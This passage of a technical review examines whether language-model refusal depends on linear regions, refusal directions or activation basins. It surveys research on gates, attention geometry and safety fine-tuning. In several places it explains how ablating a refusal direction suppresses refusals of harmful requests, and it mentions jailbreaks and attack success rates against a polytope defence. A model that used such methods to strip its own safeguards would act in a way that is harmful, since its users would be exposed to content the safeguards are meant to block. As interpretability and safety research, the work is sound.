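Trained models can also depend on large positive gate values. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained models with 9 and 30 million parameters using a gate that falls back towards zero for large positive totals. Their final prediction error was within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. But cutting off the large positive gate values in SwiGLU models that were already trained raised the error by about 7% in the smaller model and 27% in the larger one. Switching to hard gates after training could therefore break a model for reasons unrelated to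 refusal. A safer choice would be a model trained with ReLU gates, such as one of the ReLU conversions of Llama-2-7B, although its results might not carry over to SwiGLU models.

### Normalisation

Most current models apply RMSNorm before the MLP block. RMSNorm divides a token's vector by the square root of its average squared entry, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average entry, and usually adds a bias at the end.

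RMSNorm's division by the root mean square is not piecewise linear. Ignoring the learned constants, RMSNorm maps (1, 0) to about (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0, 1.41). An affine map would send the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), to the average of these outputs, about (0.71, 0.71), but RMSNorm sends it to (1, 1). The same kind of discrepancy appears for any two vectors that point in different directions, however close together they are.

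Without biases, normalisation leaves the regions as flat-sided cones, as Balestriero and colleagues argue. But the map inside each cone is no longer affine, even for a plain ReLU block, because the divisor changes with the input. With biases, as in GPT-2, the boundaries also become curved when traced back through the normalisation.

Lengthening or shortening a residual-stream vector can't flip a gate in the next block, because normalisation removes the change in length. Fine-tuning can flip a gate only by changing the vector's direction or the weights.

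### Attention

In attention, the model computes a query q for the current token, and a key k_j and a value v_j for each token j that it can draw on, namely itself and the tokens before it. The score of token j is q·k_j, divided by a constant that depends on the length of the vectors. The *softmax* turns the scores s_j into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

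output = Σ p_j v_j, where p_j = e^(s_j/τ) / Σ e^(s_l/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available tokens l. The temperature τ is 1 in an ordinary model.

Attention is not piecewise linear. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and 0 and scores s and 0, the output at τ = 1 is σ(s), an S-shaped curve with no straight segments. The values also depend on the input, so the full operation multiplies one function of the input by another, much as SwiGLU does.

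Regions reappear in the limit where the temperature goes to zero. The token with the highest score then receives all the weight, and the output is simply its value. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, describe the resulting partition of the query space for a fixed set of keys. Token j wins wherever q·k_j is larger than every other score. Because

‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j

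and ‖q‖² is the same for every token, the winner is also the token with the smallest value of ‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖². This makes the partition a *power Voronoi diagram*. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several sites. The power version gives each site a head start, which here is the squared length of its key. Long keys can therefore crowd out short ones. With keys at 3, 1 and −3 on a line, the key at 1 never wins, even when the query is also at 1, because its score of 1 loses to a score of 3.

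Attention at zero temperature is discontinuous, unlike a ReLU network. When a query crosses a boundary, the output jumps from one token's value to another's. At τ = 1, the output changes steeply but continuously. If two tokens dominate and the difference between their scores goes from −2 to 2, the first token's share of the attention weight rises from 12% to 88%. Changes like this could have shifted refusal in the attention-only LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues without any MLP gate flipping, but Cao and colleagues didn't test for it.

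The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the winning token and the boundaries between winners are the same at every temperature. Su and Liu also prove that the output stays close to the winner's value when the winner is far ahead. If it leads every other token by at least δ, the output differs from its value by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ)

where N is the number of tokens and D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other. For 100 tokens at τ = 1, a lead of 10 limits the difference to 0.45% of D, but a lead of 5 only limits it to 67%.

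When the lead is small, the highest-scoring token can have almost no effect on the output. If one of 100 tokens scores 1 higher than the other 99, which are tied, it receives only 2.7% of the attention weight. The output is then a blend of nearly all the tokens in the prompt, so knowing the query's cell helps little in predicting it.

The flat boundaries also depend on holding the keys fixed. In a real model, the keys come from the same token vectors as the queries, so each score is a product of two functions of the input, and the boundaries between winning tokens are generally quadratic surfaces in the space of whole prompts.

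### Region counts for transformers

To count regions, Su and Liu simplify the transformer until it has some. Their model has zero-temperature attention, ReLU blocks and no normalisation, and only one token's vector varies while the keys of the surrounding text stay fixed. One attention head, or independent copy of the attention operation, can split the space into at most N cells for N tokens. Several heads overlay their partitions, and each layer can subdivide the regions from the layer before. For L layers with H heads and vectors of d numbers, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to

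N^(L × min(H, d − 1))

With eight heads and two layers, the exponent is 16, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the maximum by about 65,000. The partition in a ReLU network depends only on the weights, but here it also depends on the rest of the prompt. Changing the text around a request can therefore change the arrangement of regions even when the weights stay the same.

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, study which piecewise linear functions a transformer with softmax attention can approximate. Their construction uses attention to approximate a maximum. If the scores and the values are both 1, 2 and 4, the weighted average is about 3.65. Multiplying the scores by 10 brings it to almost exactly 4. Three transformer layers can then approximate one layer of a *maxout network*, in which each unit outputs the largest of several affine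 functions. A ReLU is the special case with two functions, one of which is zero.

They then credit a transformer design with as many regions as the piecewise linear functions it can approximate to any accuracy. For T tokens, m output numbers per token and D layers, this is at least

[(mT/q)(T − 1) + 1]^(q(⌊D/3⌋ − 1)) × Σ C(mT, j)(T − 1)^j

where the sum runs over j from 0 to q, and q can be any whole number up to certain limits. With two tokens, two outputs per token and q = 2, the bound is 11 regions for three layers, 99 for six and 891 for nine. It grows exponentially with depth, because every three layers multiply it by nine.

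Gu and colleagues note that the transformers themselves are not piecewise linear. The bound describes what a transformer could imitate with some choice of weights, so it doesn't imply that Llama or any other trained model has regions of this kind. Neither result can support an argument about where a particular model refuses.

### The detached Jacobian

Although a transformer has no affine regions, it is possible to write its output for any one prompt as a linear function of the prompt's token vectors. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by running the model normally and recording three sets of numbers: the gate values, the attention weights and the normalisation factors. Treating these as constants leaves only multiplications by fixed matrices and additions. If x_i is the vector of token i, the output for that prompt is

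y = Σ J_i x_i

with one matrix J_i for each token. These matrices form the *detached Jacobian*. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input, and "detached" refers to leaving the recorded numbers out of that calculation. In models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the formula reproduced the output to about one part in a million at standard numerical precision.

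The same procedure on a ReLU network without biases would give the matrix of a linear region, valid for every input in that region. For a transformer, the matrices are valid only for the prompt that produced them. For example, a SiLU unit with input t = 1 outputs 0.731, so freezing its multiplier gives the line 0.731t. The line matches the SiLU at t = 1, but at t = 1.1 it gives 0.804 while the SiLU gives 0.825. Even at t = 1, the line's slope is 0.731, while the SiLU's is 0.928. The detached Jacobian therefore reproduces the output but does not correctly predict how it responds to a small change in the input.

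Golden acknowledges this limit, writing that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. An exact match at a single point is also easy to achieve, because for any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. The high accuracy therefore shows that the matrices were computed correctly, but it isn't evidence of a linear region.

The matrices are still informative because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest components correspond to words that Llama 3.2 3B predicts next, such as "bridge" and "most". In pilot tests, matrices from the phrase "The Golden Gate" also steered models towards mentioning the bridge in unrelated sentences, so they can have some effect beyond their original prompt.

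The method could also be used to broaden the frozen-gate test. A researcher could run the fine-tuned weights with the original model's gate values, attention weights and normalisation factors, then switch each group to its new values in turn. This would show how much each group contributed to the loss of a refusal, although the shares could depend on the order in which the groups were switched. But all these values vary continuously, so even a large effect from the gate values wouldn't show that a request had crossed a boundary.

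### Prompts as isolated points

Golden also argues that validity in a neighbourhood matters less for language models, because users type tokens and each token has one fixed vector. No prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", for example. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, but each prompt is an isolated point in a continuous space, and most of that space contains no prompts.

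This weakens any argument based on the size or number of regions in the space of token vectors. A region that contains no prompt has no effect on what users see, and a boundary close to a harmful request matters only if something moves the boundary or the request. Users can't change a token's vector by 0.001, but fine-tuning can shift a request's internal vectors by amounts that small. The relevant geometry for lost refusals is therefore where the boundaries lie around the internal vectors of real requests, and in which directions fine-tuning moves those vectors.

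## Whether regions of activation space carry meaning

Linear regions in a large network are so small that two wordings of the same harmful request would almost always fall in different regions. Refusal could therefore depend on regions only if groups of neighbouring regions share a meaning. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed such groups as the basic unit for describing what a network has learned. They call a linear region a *polytope*, the general word for a flat-sided shape.

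### The case against directions alone

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually look for directions in the space of a layer's vectors. They assume that a feature such as "this is about dogs" corresponds to a fixed direction, and that the further a vector extends along it, the stronger the feature. This approach became popular because single units often respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

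Black and colleagues see two problems with directions. A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more features than that, some must overlap. Overlapping features slightly activate each other, a situation called *superposition*. Gates can suppress this effect by keeping a unit off while the unwanted signal is below its threshold, but a description in terms of directions alone leaves this out.

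The other problem with the directions view concerns the length of the hidden vector. In a fully linear network, doubling a hidden vector would double every class score and leave the predicted class unchanged. But when the researchers scaled up the hidden vector for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah. A direction evidently keeps its usual meaning only over some range of lengths, and the directions view doesn't predict that range.

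Their alternative still gives directions meaning, but only locally. Inside one linear region the network is affine, so the scale problem disappears. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one gate, so their maps are usually similar. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions.

### Tests on images and text

The researchers collected internal vectors from InceptionV1 and from the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, then grouped nearby vectors with a standard clustering algorithm. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotion. They also clustered GPT-2 small's activation patterns, which keep only the gate states, by how many gates differed. These clusters made sense too. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped synonyms for the patients in medical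 trials.

So gate states retain information about content, but that would be true under almost any theory. Black and colleagues point out that each gate state puts a linear constraint on the vector, and that thousands of constraints confine it to a small part of the space. Clustering activation patterns is therefore much like clustering the vectors themselves, and similar text tends to produce similar vectors.

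In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested a more demanding test, which would take a direction that seems to have several meanings and check whether the vectors along it fall into separate stretches with one meaning each. In the closest published experiment, researchers extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Most of them kept a consistent meaning across many regions, which favoured the view that directions, rather than regions, carry meaning.

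They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the gates that differed and divided by the distance between the two vectors, since images of different classes are further apart. In a trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between classes and the gap widened towards the output, but an untrained network didn't show this pattern. The difference was statistically clear but small, and they measured it only in an image classifier. If language models are similar, most of the boundaries between a refused request and an answered one have little to do with refusal.

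A third prediction, that scaling a vector should change the predicted class mainly where the vector crosses a dense band of boundaries, held up less well. The researchers did find a dense shell of boundaries, roughly halfway between the original vector and the origin, in every direction they tried. But many class changes happened when they scaled the vector up, where boundaries were sparse. This is less surprising because a decision boundary can run through the middle of a linear region, as it does in the toy filter. The researchers say they're not sure whether the more accurate description is worth its extra complexity.

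### Normalisation

The argument from scale is weaker for transformers, which rescale each token's vector before every block. The same reader pointed out that the scaling factor depends on everything the vector represents, so it would be hard for a model to control. If rescaling could move a vector into a region with a different meaning, training should favour encoding meaning in directions rather than regions.

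The researchers agreed this was plausible, but replied that a model can have both. If every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, as in most current MLP blocks, each region is essentially a set of directions.

The length of a residual-stream vector still matters somewhat in a transformer. Doubling the vector leaves the next block's gates and output unchanged, but the block adds that output to a vector twice as long. The output is now half as large relative to the vector, so the sum that later layers receive points in a different direction. A change in behaviour after rescaling could therefore come from this shift in direction, even if no gate in the next block has flipped.

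The reader also objected that the directions view never assumed a linear network. Non-linear steps can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the directions are still what needs explaining at each stage. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so polytopes are useful only if they explain something that directions don't. The 2022 experiments do not meet that standard, since most of their results are compatible with both views.

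### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions in a model's behaviour instead of its gates. They took two prompts and recorded the residual-stream vector of the last token after the first layer, calling the vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

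for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they measured how far the output of the last layer moved from its original position.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved Qwen2-0.5B's activations from those for "The house at the end of the street was very" to those for the same sentence ending in "was in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again, whereas a linear model would have produced half the total change at the halfway point. They call the stretches with little change *stable regions*. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while the output of models with random weights changed at an almost constant rate. The main experiments covered three Qwen2 and two OLMo models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but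 not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

There is little evidence that stable regions follow meaning. Among the pairs of book excerpts, those with the straightest curves each shared a final token, while those with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, a token's vector probably still reflects mostly the token itself, so the regions may separate words more than meanings. Two vectors for the same word may also be so close together that the curve between them would look straight regardless of the regions.

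This matters for refusal because chat models add the same closing marker to every user message. Harmful and harmless requests would therefore have similar last-token vectors after the first layer. This experiment would probably find no boundary between them there, so it would have to start from a later layer. Starting after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

### How stable regions compare with linear regions

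Janiak and colleagues also counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had opposite signs at the two ends of each path. They typically found hundreds or thousands, although the output seemed to cross only one stable-region boundary. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than linear regions, but describe the evidence as indirect.

The count compares only the two ends of the path, so it can't show where the gates flipped. If the vector reaching the last layer also stays nearly still and then jumps, most of these flips happen during the jump. The boundary of a stable region would then be a thin band where many gates flip almost together. If the flips are instead spread along the path, each stable region contains many linear regions in which the model's outputs are almost the same. Counting flips in every layer at each of the 50 steps would distinguish these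 cases.

In a ReLU network, a flat stretch followed by a cliff requires at least one gate to flip, because the response inside a region is a straight line. The number of gates involved can vary enormously. Two units can produce a cliff on their own:

ReLU(100(x − 0.50)) − ReLU(100(x − 0.51))

A pair of ReLUs can produce a function that is 0 up to x = 0.50 and rises to 1 by x = 0.51. A thousand such pairs, each contributing a thousandth of the height and starting at a slightly different point, can produce almost the same steep rise. Freezing the gates of one of these thousand pairs would hardly change the combined function.

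A transformer's behaviour can also change abruptly without any gate changing sign, for example when attention switches from one token to another. The boundary between refusing and complying may therefore consist of very many gate boundaries, or may not correspond to any particular one. A frozen-gate test that resets one unit at a time could show no effect for any gate, even if resetting all of them together would restore the refusal.

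### Directions within plateaus

Other researchers call the same pattern an *activation plateau*. *Activation plateaus* (2025) points out that this pattern raises questions about the idea that features vary continuously along directions. But in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found in six models that a plateau's edge can depend on directions. One of the models was Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

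They rotated a vector from an early layer by increasing angles and recorded when the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Some rotations went towards a candidate feature, such as the average difference between matched sentences about men and women. Others went towards a mixture of two features. They summarised the results with an exponent p in the equation

(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1

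Here a and b are the distances moved along the two features at the plateau's edge, and a₀ and b₀ are the distances needed to reach the edge along each feature alone. If p is 2, only the overall size of the movement matters once the two features are on a common scale. If p is larger, a movement that mixes the features has to go further to reach the edge than a movement along one feature alone.

The average was 2.42 for features built from matched sentences in Gemma-2-9B, and about 2.03 for random directions. At 2.42, an even mixture has to go about 6% further than a pure feature. The effect is modest but held in all six models.

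Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as *error correction*, in which a network suppresses the noise from overlapping features but lets real features through. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness that the model learned for other reasons. Any model that gives correct answers should have plateaus, because many slightly different inputs call for the same response. Their existence alone is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores features.

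### A refusal basin

The most direct evidence about refusal comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an internal vector around a circle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how quickly the output of a few layers changed. In areas they call *basins*, the output changed slowly because the layers were moving neighbouring vectors closer together.

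In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they followed the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. At many tokens of a response they found two basins, one containing vectors from a compliant response and the other containing vectors from a refusal. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the vector of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the vectors of later tokens also tended to fall in that basin.

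Finlayson and colleagues present this as an illustration, using one harmless request and one harmful one. The illustration doesn't separate the effect of entering the basin from the effect of moving a long way along the refusal direction, which can cause a refusal by itself.

They made that comparison for languages, pushing vectors from English text towards Chinese. One method used the best fixed distance. The other adjusted the distance for each vector to reach the bottom of the deepest basin in that direction, within a set limit. On general web text, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 8.18% of the time with the fixed distance and 6.61% with the adjusted one. The basins therefore contain some useful information beyond the direction, but the fixed push already produced most of the effect.

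The researchers attribute the squeezing mainly to MLP blocks, which makes gates a plausible part of the mechanism, but they didn't count gate flips at the edges of the basins. One version of the partition account could be that fine-tuning moves harmful requests out of the refusal basin. That claim would concern much larger regions than the regions ω in the formula A_ω x + b_ω, and it could be true whichever gates flipped.

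### Regions fitted to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space according to where a model's vectors actually lie. They assume that each vector x comes from one of many clusters and has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of cluster k, the columns of W_k are ten directions in which that cluster mainly varies, and z gives the position along them. The name for this is a mixture of factor analysers. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 clusters to 100 million residual-stream vectors from each chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

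Some clusters are narrow and contain a single token in different contexts. In a cluster for the word "National", the local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Other clusters cover a broad theme, such as film genres. Llama's clusters were mostly broad, while Gemma's became mostly narrow as the number of clusters grew. Larger concepts often spread over several neighbouring clusters, as emotions do with separate clusters for happiness and surprise. Of 670 clusters that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three.

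They also tested whether the model's answers depend on the cluster or on the position inside it. They swapped parts of Gemma's internal vectors between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as intended. When the question was which continent a city belongs to, swapping only the part described by cluster centres worked about 86% of the time, the same as swapping the full description. When it was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, success fell from 80% with the full description to 39% with only the centres. They didn't test refusal, which could resemble either case.

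These clusters are "locally linear" in a different sense from the regions of a ReLU network. The vectors in a cluster lie close to a flat surface, but the network does not necessarily apply the same affine map to all of them. The fit uses only the vectors, not the weights that process them, so changing every gate in the later layers would not change the clusters.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, object that such regions have no exact geometry. They start instead from the last step of a language model, which gives token j the score w_j·h + b_j for a final vector h. This divides the space of final vectors into one flat-sided cell per token, containing the vectors for which that token scores highest. This division is a power Voronoi diagram, like the one attention produces at zero temperature.

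If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the cells for words that typically open a refusal together form an exact refusal region, at least for the first word. But the walls of these cells are decision boundaries, which would exist even in a model with no gates, and a vector can cross one without flipping any gate. Ma and Wolfinger extend this description to earlier layers by treating each layer as piecewise linear, which is only an approximation for models with smooth gates.

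### Detecting toxic text from gates

Balestriero and colleagues used the partition of the MLP blocks directly. For each token in each layer, they computed two numbers. One is the share of gates that are on, and the other is the distance from the token's vector to the nearest gate boundary. They then summarised the whole text with seven features per layer:

- the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, across tokens, of the share of gates that are on
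- the minimum, average and standard deviation, across tokens, of the distance to the nearest boundary

Taking seven features from each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gives 224 features. A linear classifier trained on these features separated toxic from non-toxic text with a ROC-AUC of 99.18%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing would give 50%. The best existing toxicity classifier in the comparison reached 82.08%, but the researchers used the existing classifiers ready-made and trained only their own on this collection of texts.

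The headline figure probably overstates how well the features detect toxicity. The texts came from several sources, including Wikipedia comments, general documents and questions. The same features identify a text's source almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 99.76% for computer code and 99.92% for medical papers. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising Wikipedia comments. The score is 89.80% in a version of the test, reported in an appendix, that explicitly includes clean Wikipedia comments among the non-toxic texts.

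The source of the text can't be the whole explanation, though. On a dataset of only Wikipedia comments, a more flexible classifier trained on the same features averaged 99.88% across six types of toxicity, while a linear classifier trained with a tenth of the labels averaged 86.30%.

So a few averages over gates contain a lot of information about a text, but this does not show that the regions store toxicity. The gates are computed from the token's vector, and linear probes can detect harmfulness from such vectors without using gates. If a vector contains a strong signal, thousands of yes-or-no tests of that vector will usually reveal it. The researchers didn't train a linear probe on the vectors for the same texts, so the results can't show whether the gates add anything.

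The features worked almost as well in Mistral-7B, scoring 98.45%, even though that model had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. They seem to capture something that ordinary language training produces, and it may have nothing to do with refusal. A model can also encode that a text is toxic and still answer. Showing that refusal depends on these gates would require changing them and observing the model's behaviour.

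### A learned safe region

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, also describe safety with a polytope, but it isn't one of the network's own regions. Their method, SaP (for "Safety Polytope"), takes the internal vector from one layer and passes it through a small added layer to obtain features f. The text counts as safe if

φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for every k

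where each k is one flat side, or *facet*, of the polytope. The method learns the facets and the added layer from examples labelled safe or unsafe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. During generation, it makes a small change to any vector that falls outside the polytope, to bring it back inside.

SaP adds a single safe region with a few dozen walls. These walls are decision boundaries that the researchers placed using labels, and the model's gates switch at them only by coincidence.

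It worked well as a defence on some models. The average success rate of nine attacks fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama-2-7B and from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B, with almost no loss on a standard test of knowledge. But Ministral's corrected answers were incoherent under many attacks.

Much of SaP's ability to recognise unsafe text comes from a single facet. On a labelled safety dataset, SaP with Ministral classified 76.8% of examples correctly using one facet and only 82.5% using 40. A single facet is close to a linear probe, although it acts on the output of the added layer. Extra facets helped much more with blocking attacks, and Llama-2-7B needed about 20 to bring the attack success rate close to zero.

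Chen and colleagues also found that classifying unsafe examples accurately does not guarantee good control of behaviour. For Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neural network recognised unsafe examples more accurately than the polytope (97.28% against 91.24%) but was less effective at guiding corrections to the model's vectors. A high detection score, including the one from gate statistics, is therefore weak evidence about what makes a model refuse.

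## Where refusal is computed and what safety training changes

Researchers study what makes a model refuse by changing something inside it and observing its behaviour. Some edit the internal vectors while the model runs. Others compare the weights before and after safety training, or copy weights from a safety-trained model into a version without that training.

### A direction that controls refusal

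The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless requests, and measuring it takes only a few dozen requests of each kind. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that this single direction controls refusal in safety-trained models. As summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, removing the direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones.

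If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and v is an internal vector, removing the direction means replacing v with

v − (v·r̂) r̂

This sets the component along r̂ to zero and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that zero is an arbitrary target, because a model's typical vectors can lie far from the origin. Suppose the average vector is (4, 3) for requests a model answers and (6, 3) for requests it refuses, so the refusal direction r is (2, 0). Removing this direction from a harmful request at (6.2, 1) gives (0, 1). Along r, the result is 4 units from the average answered request, while the original vector was only 2.2 units away.

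Marshall and colleagues therefore measure refusal from a reference point v₀, the average for answered requests:

α = r·(v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

In the example, α is 0 for a typical answered request, 1 for a typical refused one, and 1.1 for the vector (6.2, 1). The method sets refusal to a chosen level α′ by replacing v with v + (α′ − α)r. Setting α′ to 0 moves (6.2, 1) to (4, 1).

They used this method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. The reference point mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that doesn't use standard attention. Simply removing the direction made this model produce gibberish, but setting α to 0 produced a fluent answer to a harmful request. In Llama 3 8B, the method came close to full control only with α at −0.5 and 1.5, not at 0 and 1. The measured direction may therefore be slightly wrong, or part of what determines refusal may lie outside it.

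Marshall and colleagues use one r and one v₀ for every prompt, so "affine" has a wider scope here than it does for linear regions, where each affine map holds only inside its own region. Their result is also about controlling refusal, and a formula can reliably set the level of refusal without being the one that later layers compute.

### Several directions with a shared core

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

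Adding any of the eleven directions still had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Rates this close to 100% can't differ much, but the trade-off was also much the same when the directions were added more weakly. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusal, such as a legal warning or a reminder that the model isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in Qwen-7B, where it hardly changed the refusal rate.

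Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, removing one category's direction stopped between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the category and the model. In Gemma, ten of the eleven removals stopped fewer than 5%. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 69.5% to 87.1% across the three models. In a separate test, removing the core safety direction suppressed most refusals made on safety grounds, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompts. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, in which they found a small core of features shared across the categories and a longer tail of features specific to a topic or style.

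*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more closely matched prompts. For example, a model might decline to give a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. The researchers built 213 sets of four prompts, each with one prompt for each kind of refusal and a harmless counterpart to each. At the best layer, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common axis, but this follows from the cosine similarity, since two unit vectors with cosine c always have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along the line midway between them.

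The signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the final layers, so Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies a reason. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) instead favours separate mechanisms. It splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into two parts, one that has effects from layer 9 onwards and another that has effects only from layer 20. Removing the later part at layer 31 changed first-person refusals into third-person warnings about the danger of the request.

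*Minionese* also describes two earlier revisions of the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, which they call polyhedral concept cones. These cones are unrelated to the ones that gates cut out in an MLP block. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the instruction, from a refusal direction, measured just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppress refusal while the model's vectors still mark the request as harmful.

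### What a shared direction implies about regions

Two different requests almost never produce the same activation pattern, so a direction that works on hundreds of requests has to work across a huge number of linear regions. Suppose the layers after the edit were a ReLU network with a refusal score of a_ω·x + b_ω in region ω. Adding a small multiple t of r would change the score by

t (a_ω·r)

A larger push crosses region boundaries, and the score then changes by t times the average of a_ω·r along the path. If each region produced refusals in its own unrelated way, a_ω·r would be positive in some regions and negative in others, and no single direction could reliably raise the score. The success of refusal directions is therefore good evidence against the strictest version of the partition account, in which refusal is specific to individual regions.

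Refusal could depend on one gate, or a few, whatever the rest of the activation pattern is. A partition boundary can run through the entire space with many regions on each side, so finding refusal in many regions isn't evidence against gates.

Suppose a ReLU unit has input x1 − 5, where x1 is the vector's position along the refusal direction, and the refusal score is 4·ReLU(x1 − 5) − 1. A harmless request at x1 = 4 leaves the unit off and scores −1, so the model answers. Adding 2 along the refusal direction moves the request to x1 = 6, which switches the unit on and raises the score to 3, so the model refuses. This works for every request at x1 = 4, whichever region its other coordinates place it in. If the unit were held off, the score would stay at −1, so the refusal depends on the unit switching on.

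In the other direction, a harmful request starts at x1 = 6 with a score of 3. As x1 falls, the score reaches zero at x1 = 5.25, and the model stops refusing with the unit still on and no gate flipped. Starting a refusal can therefore require the unit to flip even though ending one does not. Fine-tuning weakens refusals, so experiments that induce refusals are a poor guide to whether fine-tuning weakens them through flips.

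Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how the refusal direction acts on later layers. They pushed Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B towards refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones, while blocking one route at a time. They measured the average loss in the steering's success at changing the models' behaviour:

| Intervention during steering | Average loss of effect |
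|---|---|
| Keep all attention scores at their original levels | 8.83% |
| Remove the direction from the inputs of MLP blocks | 45.17% |
| Remove the direction from the inputs to attention values | 47.00% |
| Keep all attention values as they were | 64.00% |

The small loss in the top row suggests that steering doesn't mainly work by switching attention from one token to another. When the attention scores are fixed, attention only takes a fixed weighted sum of the values, so most of the effect passes through those sums and the MLP blocks.

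The MLP result can't separate the effects of gate flips from those of changes within a region, because removing the direction from a block's input undoes both. Cheng and colleagues leave the role of the MLP blocks to future work. Freezing the MLP gates, as they froze the attention scores, would test whether steering works without gate flips.

### Safety training in a synthetic language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training leads a model to refuse some requests and answer others. They invented a language so that they could fully control what counts as unsafe. They treated a request as a combination of a task and an object, with its safety depending on both. For example, asking how to design a bomb is dangerous, but asking how to design a bicycle or asking for the history of bombs is fine.

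In the synthetic language, grammar rules generate strings of symbols that represent objects. Task symbols specify how the model should transform a string, replacing each symbol with another according to a fixed table. Some combinations of task and string type count as unsafe. The researchers first trained a small transformer, with six layers and about three million parameters, to carry out every task. They then used safety training to teach it to output a single "null" symbol for unsafe combinations and handle the rest as before. They compared three methods: supervised training on the desired outputs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and unlearning, which also trains the model away from the undesired outputs.

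After safety training, the MLP activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised training did. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models showed similar clusters for 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions in ordinary English.

### The weight change and the gates

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues looked at the first weight matrix of the MLP block, which turns a token's 192 numbers into the totals of 768 units. They write the change from safety training as

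ΔW = W_ST − W_IT

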